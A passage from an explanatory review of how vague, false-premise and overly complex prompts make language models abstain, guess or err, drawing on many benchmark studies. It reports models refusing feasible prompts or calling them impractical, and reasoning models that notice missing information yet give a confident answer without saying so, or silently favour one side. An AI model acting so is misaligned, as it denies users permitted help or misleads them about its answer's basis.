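Selective risk rose by 18 points for Gemma 3 but by only 3 for Nemotron. The study did not test why.

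It also did not include proprietary models, which may vary much more. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. These questions were not vague, so the figures do not predict how often each model would ask which chief the user meant. But the wide range is a reason not to assume that every model asks about a third of the time.

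A high abstention rate is not evidence of good judgement. When the researchers replaced the correct option with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra had one of the two largest increases, at 11 points, but it had already abstained on most of the questions it could have answered.

### Hedging as a warning sign

If a model guesses which chief the user meant, a phrase such as "assuming you mean Geronimo" lets the user catch a wrong guess. Sadi and colleagues searched the 471 answers to vague questions for phrases that named an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Only 27 answers (5.7%) contained such a phrase, although this kind of search can miss unusual wording.

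More general expressions of doubt were not much better warnings. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3% of those to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A user therefore could not tell from a hedge, or from the lack of one, whether the model had guessed the subject.

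Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to be of much use. A user who ignored every hedged answer in the study would have discarded about 128 of the 518 wrong answers and 72 of the 651 right ones, which would have lowered the share of wrong answers only from 44% to 40%. The AUROC for predicting errors from the wording was 0.56, barely better than chance.

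Only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive wording such as "definitely". The other 73.2% counted in the 75.3% belonged to a middle category that included both plain statements and answers with words such as "likely" or "generally". Some of those words express mild doubt, so the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt must have been lower than 75.3%. The instruction to be concise may also have discouraged the models from adding caveats.

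### How a scoring mistake nearly hid the clarifying questions

The results depend heavily on a correction that Sadi and colleagues made after the scoring. Both raters had marked many replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as wrong answers, although the study's rules counted them as abstentions. In the sample they both scored, the raters agreed 92.5% of the time on whether answers were right, but this did not reveal the mistake because both had marked all 19 such replies in the sample as wrong.

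With help from an AI model, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that contained a request for clarification or a refusal, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. Of these, 238 were replies to vague questions. They make up all but one of the 239 abstentions in the first table above, so the clarification rate comes almost entirely from the relabelling. Without it, about two thirds of the responses to vague questions would have counted as wrong, instead of 34.5%.

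The correction follows the study's rules, and the published data lists every label that changed. But the researchers made the correction after seeing the responses, and the raters could tell from the wording which questions were vague. A second team could check the 33.7% by rescoring the published responses.

The study also compares 78 general questions with 64 specialist ones. When the models attempted an answer, they were wrong 57.4% of the time on specialist questions and 34.0% of the time on general ones. This is weak evidence about specialist subjects, because the two groups came largely from different benchmarks. More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which contains adversarial questions that are not necessarily about rare facts. Also, 14 of the 142 questions asked the models to choose from options that were missing from the prompt, which made even the full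 version unanswerable. The main result holds without those 14, with selective risk still rising from 34.1% to 48.8%.

### Which problems models notice

Early benchmarks for vague questions usually covered one kind of problem. CLAMBER (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can identify ambiguous requests and clarify them. AbstentionBench is much broader, with 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

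The main measure is recall, the share of questions where a model should abstain on which it does. Declining, asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and answering each possible reading all count as abstaining. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions included the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could have biased its judgements, although the instructions warned that the labels might be unreliable.

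The average recall of the 20 models ranged from 43% to 71%. Larger models were not consistently better. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. The type of question mattered more than size, as the results for the 8-billion-parameter version show.

| Why the model should abstain | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| The answer may have changed since training | 95% |
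| It is unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Nobody knows the answer | 79% |
| The answer is a matter of opinion | 73% |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | 69% |
| The question contains a false premise | 53% |

Missing context was sometimes easy to detect. Llama abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems with necessary information removed, but on only 53% of graduate-level science questions altered the same way. On MediQ, a set of medical questions with no details about the patient, some models almost never abstained. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), which tested a method for making models abstain, also found that missing context was the most difficult category. Even with that method, the models handled only 17% to 42% of such questions correctly, compared with 64% to 72% of questions that nobody can answer.

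Training may be part of the reason. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3 through the stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. It got better at abstaining on most types of question but worse when context was missing, with a sharp drop when it was trained to imitate example responses. They suggest the examples included too few prompts with missing context. This would fit the account of InstructGPT's training, in which contractors skipped any prompt whose task was very unclear.

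Models also seem much better at noticing that something is missing than that there are several candidates. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each with an image of the scene. On average, the models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that referred to a missing object but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one. As a hypothetical example, a robot asked for a mug cannot bring one if the room has none. If there are two, it can bring either and appear to have done what the user asked. The Georgia question may be similar, since a model can readily answer either reading.

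### False premises

Kirichenko and colleagues asked OLMo 7B when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. The model replied that he began the novel in 1938 and finished it in 1939, but also that it was published in America in June 1938. The reply did not mention that Orwell wasn't the author.

Some newer models are much better at objecting to nonsensical premises. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted them at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to object more than 70% of the time.

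Those figures come from BullshitBench. Arena, a platform that compares language models, describes the benchmark's second version as a set of 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. More than 80 models from 16 developers have answered them. Three language models grade each response as a clear objection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the nonsense. Arena reports that Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models score far higher than models from all other developers.

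The benchmark has weaknesses. One of the three graders is itself a Claude model, and the graders agree only about 80% of the time. *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal website, argues that the grading is too strict, because many responses that partly recognize the problem are counted as accepting the nonsense. All 100 questions are also nonsense, so a model that objected to every question would get a perfect score. Objecting too often is a real risk. In Wagner's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B also objected to more than half of the sound questions when instructed to look for false assumptions.

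Even so, a large improvement within one family of models suggests that developers can do much to reduce this failure. AbstentionBench's results for false premises come from older models, so they may not hold for the best current ones.

### Whether reasoning makes models worse at abstaining

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain, even though reasoning step by step gives a model more opportunity to detect that a question is incomplete. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

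| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same, with reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same, with reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Accuracy rose slightly, but recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most.

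In one example, s1.1 is asked how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when the top is 3 metres above the ground, but is given neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. The model soon writes that the length is missing and that the user may have forgotten to include it. It then tries a length of 5 metres because textbook problems often use that, tries other lengths, and works backwards from the four answer options. Its final answer is option B, 6√2 metres per second, with no mention of the missing length.

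When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. They suspect that reasoning training rewards definite answers too strongly.

The large drops come from just two models, and other results in the same paper suggest that the effect varies. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers. Making o1 reason for longer had no consistent effect. Tülu 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points.

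Later work has confirmed the basic finding on more models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, but the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. This happened even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on.

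The same researchers gave 24 of the questions to people and included 83 participants in the final analysis. The participants recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. The comparison is not quite even, because people chose between two buttons after seeing examples of both types of question, while the models had to write a response. When people answered an incomplete question, they tended to rely on their own situation. For example, someone asked who the prime minister is might name the leader of the country they live in. Models were more likely to make up a typical number, such as the usual number of students on a campus, and calculate with it.

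In the robot study, GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions abstained less when the researchers increased their reasoning effort. Gu and colleagues tested several closed and open models that were highly accurate on complete questions, and found that they abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information.

More reasoning has mixed effects on how models handle false premises. The BullshitBench critique compares 25 pairs of results, each from one model at two levels of reasoning. More reasoning helped in 8 pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. It mostly helped models from Anthropic, Alibaba and xAI, and mostly hurt those from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot. This is one person's analysis, but it is evidence that reasoning doesn't always make models more gullible.

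These results also matter for the study of missing subjects, in which Sadi and colleagues set three models to their lowest level of reasoning and turned reasoning off in the two Gemma models. More reasoning might have helped the models recall the facts, but the other evidence gives little reason to expect that they would have asked for clarification more often.

The loss of abstention does not seem to be an unavoidable result of reasoning. The researchers who ran the human comparison also trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Their reward for each response was

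reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer, or for abstaining when the question has no answer, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning contains n sentences, and sentence k is the first to identify the missing information. A model that identifies the missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total (k = 10, n = 40) scores 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences in total instead (k = 10, n = 12), it scores about 0.92.

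This reward improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. A simpler reward that also penalized length lowered accuracy by 9 points. But a reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 2 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on unanswerable questions and giving credit for abstaining on them, which ordinary reasoning training seldom does.

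## Overly complex prompts

Several things can make a prompt too complex, and they tend to cause different mistakes.

| Source of complexity | Example | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sentences | A question with one condition inside another | A wrong reading, so that the model answers a slightly different question |
| Many constraints | A week of dinners with limits on cost, time and ingredients | A dropped requirement |
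| Irrelevant detail | A request to define mitosis that also mentions a trip to Italy | A wrong reading, if the model treats the detail as relevant |
| Conflicting instructions | An email of exactly five sentences and at least ten | A dropped requirement, usually without a warning |
| Length | One rule early in a very long conversation | A forgotten rule or an overlooked passage |

These don't usually lead directly to an invented fact, but complexity can cause one indirectly. Suppose a user asks for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and the model can recall only seven. It has to return a short list, include films that don't qualify or make some up.

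Researchers have observed the dropped requirements in this table directly, using programs that check each one. The entries for nested sentences and irrelevant detail are more tentative, because the largest study of them records only whether an answer was wrong, not why.

### Which questions GPT-4o got wrong

That study is by Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?* They took 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets and looked for features of wording that go with wrong answers:

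1. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, rephrased each question, and the researchers kept six versions that were close in meaning to the original. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a benchmark question from its training data.
2. GPT-4o answered the six versions, and a language model judged each answer.
3. The researchers called a question safe if GPT-4o got none of the six wrong, borderline if it got one to three wrong, and risky if it got four to six wrong.
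4. GPT-4o also labelled each question for 17 linguistic features, such as negation and rare words. Software measured the question's length, its number of clauses and the depth of its grammar.

Each answer's score also includes two measures of how much its wording overlaps with the correct answer. These have a combined weight of 0.4 and the threshold for a hallucination is 0.5, so only the judge's verdict, with a weight of 0.6, can decide the result. Every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, whether the model invented something or misread the question.

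Watson and colleagues then fitted an ordinal model, which is a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no exact distance between them:

P(Y > k) ÷ P(Y ≤ k) = e^(η − τ_k)

Y is the category of the question (0 for safe, 1 for borderline and 2 for risky), and τ_k is the cut-off between categories k and k + 1. η is the sum of the coefficients for the question's features. A feature with coefficient β therefore multiplies the odds of a worse category by e^β, its odds ratio. For lack of specificity, β is 0.868, so the odds ratio is 2.38.

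The last column below shows what each odds ratio would do to a question that otherwise had a 20% chance of being risky.

| Feature | Odds ratio | A 20% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 37% |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 31% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 25% |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 24% |
| Words such as "it" or "they" that refer to something else | 1.24 | 24% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 22% |
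| Domain specificity | 1.00 | 20% |
| Query length | 0.81 | 17% |
| Number of clauses | 0.77 | 16% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 8% |

Length and number of clauses are quantities, so each of their ratios is for one step on a rescaled measure. The size of these ratios can't be compared with those for yes-or-no features.

Lack of specificity had the largest harmful effect, which agrees with the experiment in which Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from otherwise identical questions. Clause complexity, the use of several subordinate clauses in one question, had the second largest. For example, a user might ask which regulators, according to a memo that leaked, will approve something first if a trial succeeds. A model that loses track of how the clauses depend on each other may answer a different question.

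GPT-4o labelled about 81% of the questions as domain-specific, many of them from trivia and Wikipedia datasets. The label therefore barely separates specialist questions from ordinary ones, and its ratio of 1.00 does not mean that specialist questions are safe. Answerability has the strongest protective association. A question counts as answerable if it has a verifiable answer, unlike a forecast or a request for an opinion, so rewording a question often can't make it answerable without changing what it asks.

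To get closer to cause and effect, Watson and colleagues compared questions that came from similar datasets and had similar other features. In this comparison, lack of specificity raised the chance of a risky result by 20 to 21 percentage points, and clause complexity raised it by 8 to 10. They did not estimate the effect of excessive details, because only about 2% of the questions had any and too few of the other questions were comparable.

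Even the adjusted figures are observational. Complicated questions may also be about harder subjects, and matching on 17 labels cannot rule this out. The same model both labelled and answered the questions, so it may have applied labels such as "lack of specificity" more often to questions that it found confusing. The signs of the main effects stayed the same when the researchers left out any one dataset, but they tested only GPT-4o, and only in English. The study is a reasonable guide to which kinds of wording to test, but it does not show how much a current model would improve if a user simplified a sentence.

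### Why longer questions looked safer

Two rows in the table seem to contradict the rest. Longer prompts and prompts with more clauses are associated with lower hallucination risk, although complex clauses are associated with higher risk. However, Watson and colleagues also found that risk rises with length for open-ended questions.

This is probably because the datasets contain different types of question. Extractive questions, where the user supplies a passage containing the answer, were risky only 8% of the time, compared with 23% for multiple-choice questions and 45% for open-ended questions without a passage. The study counts any accompanying text as part of a question's length, so easy extractive questions tend to be long. The odds ratios above come from a version of the model that doesn't account for dataset or question type, so its estimate for length partly reflects whether the prompt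 contains the answer.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse the result:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 900 questions, 40% risky | 100 questions, 60% risky |
| With a passage | 100 questions, 8% risky | 900 questions, 8% risky |
| All together | 1,000 questions, 37% risky | 1,000 questions, 13% risky |

Length makes the open-ended questions worse and has no effect on the others, but long questions look much safer overall.

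The same mixture could explain the two results for clauses. Clause complexity is a yes-or-no label for tangled sentences, whereas the clause count is calculated by software. A supplied passage probably adds many simple clauses to that count. Watson and colleagues offer another explanation, that extra structure provides useful context. Both explanations could be true, since adding "in 2024, in France" makes a question longer and clearer.

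Risk rises for long open-ended questions, but this does not prove that length causes errors. Some of these questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require the model to combine several facts, so the longer questions may simply be harder.

### Why small failure rates add up

With many constraints, a model can be good at each one and still fail most prompts. If it meets each constraint with probability p, and one failure doesn't affect the chance of another, then

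P(all k constraints met) = p^k

| Success on each constraint | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, a response to a prompt with 20 constraints meets 19 on average, but only about a third of responses meet all 20. Whether that matters depends on the task. An essay with one sentence too many is still useful, but a dinner plan for someone with a nut allergy is useless if it includes nuts.

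A prompt can contain more constraints than it appears to. A request for seven recipes of exactly 80 words each states one word limit, but the model has to meet it seven times. If it had a 90% chance of meeting the limit on each recipe, it would succeed on all seven in about 48% of responses.

Success rates vary widely between constraints. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with up to ten instructions and programming tasks with up to six. GPT-4o's success rates on single writing instructions included 100% for adding a title, 100% for avoiding commas, 98% for including keywords, 87% for the number of paragraphs and 73% for the number of sentences. Multiplying these five rates gives a 62% chance of meeting all five constraints. Without the sentence count, the chance rises to 85%, so removing one difficult constraint can help more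 than removing several easy ones.

The measured success rate also depends on how a study checks the responses. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of research on instruction load, reports that Harada and colleagues measured a full success rate of 65.7% with ten instructions when a language model judged the responses, but 21.3% when a program checked the same requirements. A model acting as judge can apparently miss broken constraints, just as the model that wrote the response did.

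### Tests with up to 12 constraints

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested the calculation on 15 models with prompts containing one to 12 constraints. A program checked all 36 types of constraint, which included rules about paragraphs, word length and required words, and stranger ones such as a ban on a particular letter. Another program rejected combinations that no text could satisfy.

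| | Constraints met | Prompts with every constraint met | Number of constraints at which full success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models began failing more than half of the prompts at three constraints or fewer. Stronger recent models handled more constraints, but even GPT-5.5 met all of them less than half the time when a prompt had seven.

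Constraint failures were close to independent of each other. Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints failed together, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067. The main exceptions were pairs of constraints that depend on the same part of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences can also fail a rule about the first letter of each sentence.

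However, constraint failures were not equally independent for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B met a similar share of individual constraints, but Gemini met all of them in three times as many prompts, so its failures must have been concentrated in fewer responses. For instance, a response that runs out of space may fail nearly every constraint at once.

The simple calculation also assumes that success on each constraint stays the same as the prompt gets longer, which was not the case. The average across models was

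success on each constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. It fell from 72% for a single constraint to about 41% for eight. Claude Opus 4.7 had the slowest decline, keeping 97.7% of its success rate with each added constraint. Suppose a model starts at 95% and declines at that rate. With ten constraints, its success on each one is down to 77%, and if failures are independent it meets all ten only about 7% of the time, instead of the 60% in the table above. For difficult constraints, the simple calculation can therefore be much too optimistic.

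The average rates should not go into the formula, though. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the models met all eight constraints 5.7% of the time. Some models and some sets of constraints did far better than average and account for most of the successes.

Models often came close to meeting the constraints they failed. When a prompt banned repeated words, responses averaged 78.6% for partial compliance but passed only 28.4% of the time. These near misses suggest that the models usually interpreted the request correctly but failed to follow it fully. As constraints accumulated, compliance fell most for rules that a model must track through the whole text. Models still obeyed a ban on one particular word about 90% of the time.

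Some failures may come from the test's output limits. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model moved from tenth place to second. Models handled one or two more constraints when they could correct their own answers or had five attempts at the same prompt. Telling them to plan first made no consistent difference. The five attempts helped only about two fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because a model tended to fail the same prompts each time.

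### Thousands of keywords

Current models look far more capable on a different test. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best models included 68%. Most errors were omissions, and models were more likely to include keywords that came earlier in the list.

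In May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test on newer models. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the new models did so well at 500 keywords that Arize needed a list of 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the keywords in most tests with up to 5,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included slightly more than half at 2,000.

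At the largest sizes, several models failed in ways other than dropping individual words. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all its output on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude often refused to answer, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter, even after Arize had tried to remove the dangerous ones.

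GPT-5.5 can thus include thousands of keywords but often fails a prompt with seven constraints. The difference is partly due to scoring. Arize reports the share of keywords included, whereas a report with 99% of 5,000 keywords would fail by Vasileva's standard because it lacks 50 of them.

The constraints also differ in kind. A model meets a requirement to include "revenue" as soon as it writes the word, but a limit of exactly 50 words applies to the whole text, and any later sentence can break it. Arize suggests that developers can now write much longer instruction files, but its test is weak evidence for rules that must hold throughout a response. The results also come from a company blog post and are based on few runs, including only 92 calls to GPT-5.5.

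Kutomanov's own experiment gives another reason not to expect a single limit. He gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 rules, but when every word in the text needed replacing, it reached that accuracy with only about 18. The difficulty therefore depends on how often the rules apply as well as on how many there are.

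Results on tests based on realistic instructions fall between these extremes. In his review, Kutomanov reports that the best models fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions in AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from real AI applications. GPT-5 met every criterion in about 78% of the expert-written conversations in AdvancedIF, although a language model judged the responses. Eliav tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost every response from each model broke at least one.

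Constraints can also make the content of an answer less accurate. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which a formatting requirement lowered one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. A user who asks for an unusual format may therefore get a false answer, whether or not the format is correct.

### Conflicting instructions

When two instructions contradict each other, a model should tell the user or ask which one matters more. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They wrote 100 requests for things such as emails, stories and travel plans, then added constraints, and then contradictions. In one prompt, the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences that opens with "I hope this message finds you well", but later asks for at least ten sentences and an opening apology.

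Most of the commercial models could find contradictions when the researchers asked them to. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that falls if a model misses contradictions or reports ones that do not exist. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 91.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%.

When simply asked to write the email or story, models seldom mentioned the contradictions in the prompt. GPT-4o went straight to a response in 97.5% of cases with one or two contradictions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in 9% it resolved the contradiction itself and said so. Strong models were more likely to alert the user when the prompt contained more contradictions.

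This resembles the behaviour of reasoning models that detect missing information but answer anyway. However, asking a model directly about contradictions prompts it to check for them, so the detection scores do not prove that it detected the problem while writing.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when a prompt gave models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as adviser to the buyer and adviser to the seller. Models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time in direct checks, but stated it explicitly in only 22% of responses to ordinary tasks. Another 36% of those responses mentioned some tension, and 42% mentioned none.

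In 45% of responses, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but a third of these still leaned towards one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of responses clearly favoured the buyer and 14% the seller. A user who wanted balanced advice could easily miss the bias, since the response may contain nothing false.

Models were more likely to answer for each role separately when the prompt named two distinct roles, and more likely to favour one side when the prompt blended the roles' traits into a single description. However, Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge the responses, and opposing roles are not always incompatible, since a person can be both helpful and cautious.

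Vasileva's benchmark also includes 444 prompts that are logically impossible to satisfy, and it covers stronger models. Some of the prompts ban the letter "e" but require the word "telephone". On prompts of this kind, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the banned letter, so in the other 27% they met neither requirement. Models seem to be consistent in which instruction they drop, but a user who doesn't know the pattern can't predict which one they will follow.

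It is less clear how often the newest reasoning models warn the user. Lee and colleagues tested five small and mid-sized models, He and colleagues' most recent model dates from September 2025, and Vasileva's pass rates do not distinguish responses with a warning from those without. Vasileva did find that some models refuse prompts that are possible to fulfill. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible prompts they failed, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5.

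### Irrelevant detail

Watson and colleagues give this example of a question with excessive details: "In my blue notebook from last summer's trip to Italy, can you define mitosis?" A model is unlikely to misinterpret this question. An irrelevant number in a mathematics problem is more likely to mislead a model, which may treat the number as necessary to the solution.

The odds ratio of 1.28 is weak evidence of harm, since few of the questions had excessive details and the researchers could not match them with similar questions. A test by Dong and colleagues, which Kutomanov describes, comes closer to an experiment. They gave models several versions of each task, some reworded and some with a distracting addition, and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on every version. Scores fell by up to 61.8% compared with usual scoring. GPT-5 was the most robust, with a drop of 18.3%.

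Part of that drop comes from requiring success on every version. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on each of three versions, independently, will succeed on all three only 86% of the time, even if the additions do no harm. The results also combine distracting additions with rewording, so they suggest that GPT-5 is still sensitive to changes that should not matter, but they don't show how much irrelevant detail alone affects it.

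Wang and Sun, also in Kutomanov's review, ran a cleaner test using out-of-date information. Models read a stream of updates to various items and then gave the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated, and it also fell when the number of items increased but the text stayed the same length. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from almost 100% with two items to less than 5% with 46. A model can get this task wrong without inventing anything, because the text contains many outdated values it could give instead.

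### Long prompts and long conversations

Length can cause problems even when a prompt contains nothing contradictory. Kutomanov summarizes several tests of this, including NoLiMa, in which a model has to find one fact in a long text and the question shares no obvious words with the sentence that contains it. All 13 models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them fell below half their original accuracy, and GPT-4o dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Earlier research found that models are most likely to overlook information in the middle of a text. These tests used models from 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

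Long responses have a similar effect. In LongGenBench, the prompt specifies what should appear at particular points in a very long text. At 16,000 tokens, Qwen2-72B met 24% of these requirements, and about 45% of the long responses degenerated into repetition.

In conversations, models stop following instructions that they followed earlier. On Multi-IF, which adds a new instruction at each turn, the reasoning model o1-preview followed 87.7% of instructions on the first turn but 70.7% on the third. SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark, tests conversations of up to 50 turns. Accuracy in following a single instruction fell by more than 11% over the conversation, and by more than 38% when there were several instructions from the start.

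Complex prompts are difficult partly because models have to find the instructions again. In MMMT-IF, users set requirements at different points in a conversation about images. Repeating all the requirements at the end made the prompt longer, but it raised the share that models met by an average of 22 percentage points.

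## When a model should ask instead of answering

A clarifying question always takes some of the user's time, while a guess costs nothing if it turns out to be right. Suppose a prompt has two readings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A model that answers the likelier one misses what the user meant 40% of the time. Asking is then better if it costs less than 40% of what a wrong guess would cost. In general, a model should ask when

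C < (1 − p) × L

where C is the cost of asking, p is the probability of the likeliest reading and L is the cost of a wrong answer.

This assumes that the model can answer correctly once it knows what the user meant. If it can do so only with probability a, a direct answer is right with probability p × a and an answer after a clarifying question is right with probability a. The condition becomes

C < a × (1 − p) × L

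If the two possible meanings of a question have probabilities of 60% and 40%, asking is worth up to 36% of L when a is 90%, but only 4% of L when a is 10%. For example, if the model knows almost nothing about either of two obscure painters, there is little point in asking which one the user means.

### Stakes, readings and other ways to respond

A model can also answer every reading of a question, or answer one and state its assumption. The table below compares the average number of seconds lost under these options in a hypothetical case. The user needs 30 seconds to reply to a question or correct a stated assumption. If the model silently guesses wrong, the user needs 5 minutes to notice and correct the mistake. Each unwanted answer also takes 6 seconds to wait for and read if answers are short, and 3 minutes if they are long.

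| | Two readings (60/40), short answers | Two readings (60/40), long answers | Ten equally likely readings, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 122 | 192 | 275 |
| Guess and state the assumption | 14 | 84 | 32 |
| Answer every reading | 6 | 180 | 54 |
| Ask | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Guessing silently is the worst option in every column. The question of Georgia's capital has two readings and short answers, so the model should give both capitals. For questions with two readings, giving both answers is best unless an unwanted answer wastes more than 20 seconds. Between 20 and 45 seconds, answering with a stated assumption is best, and above 45 seconds the model should ask.

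Higher stakes can justify asking even when the model is nearly certain. If a payment to the wrong person takes three hours to recover, a 1% chance of a mistake wastes an average of 108 seconds, more than the 30 seconds it takes to ask. Stating an assumption after sending the money doesn't prevent the mistake.

The calculation works only if the model detects that a request has more than one reading. Models often miss this, as in the tests with ambiguous robot instructions.

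### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, contains an informal version of this calculation, in which a model weighs the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first try to fill gaps from the conversation, files or the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear.

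The examples in the October 2025 version mostly agree with the table:

- A user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" counts as a violation.
- A user asks who is on the Giants' roster. Three well-known teams have that name and a roster is long, so the model should ask or cover them all. If it remembers that the user is a San Francisco fan, it can answer directly.
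- A user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The model should ask about the tone and any shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.
- A developer wants Python code translated into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the output. The model should choose a runtime environment itself and not ask, since a program may be reading the output.

The same document ranks the possible results when a model is uncertain, from best to worst:

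1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

This contradicts the usual benchmark scoring, in which no answer and a wrong answer both earn zero. But a ranking isn't enough to decide when to guess, because it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that a hedged right answer is worth 1 point more than no answer, and a hedged wrong answer is worth w points less. Guessing is then better than not answering only if the chance of being right exceeds w ÷ (1 + w), which is 50% if w is 1 and 75% if w is 3. The ranking doesn't include clarifying questions.

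OpenAI's examples also cover unfamiliar facts and demanding constraints. If a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a string of 32 characters that a model is unlikely to have memorized, the model should recommend a program that computes it. If a user asks for a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, the model should write the poem and suggest that the user check the count. If a photograph of a pill bottle is too blurry to read, the model should ask the user for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both guessing ibuprofen and replying "I can't answer that" as violations.

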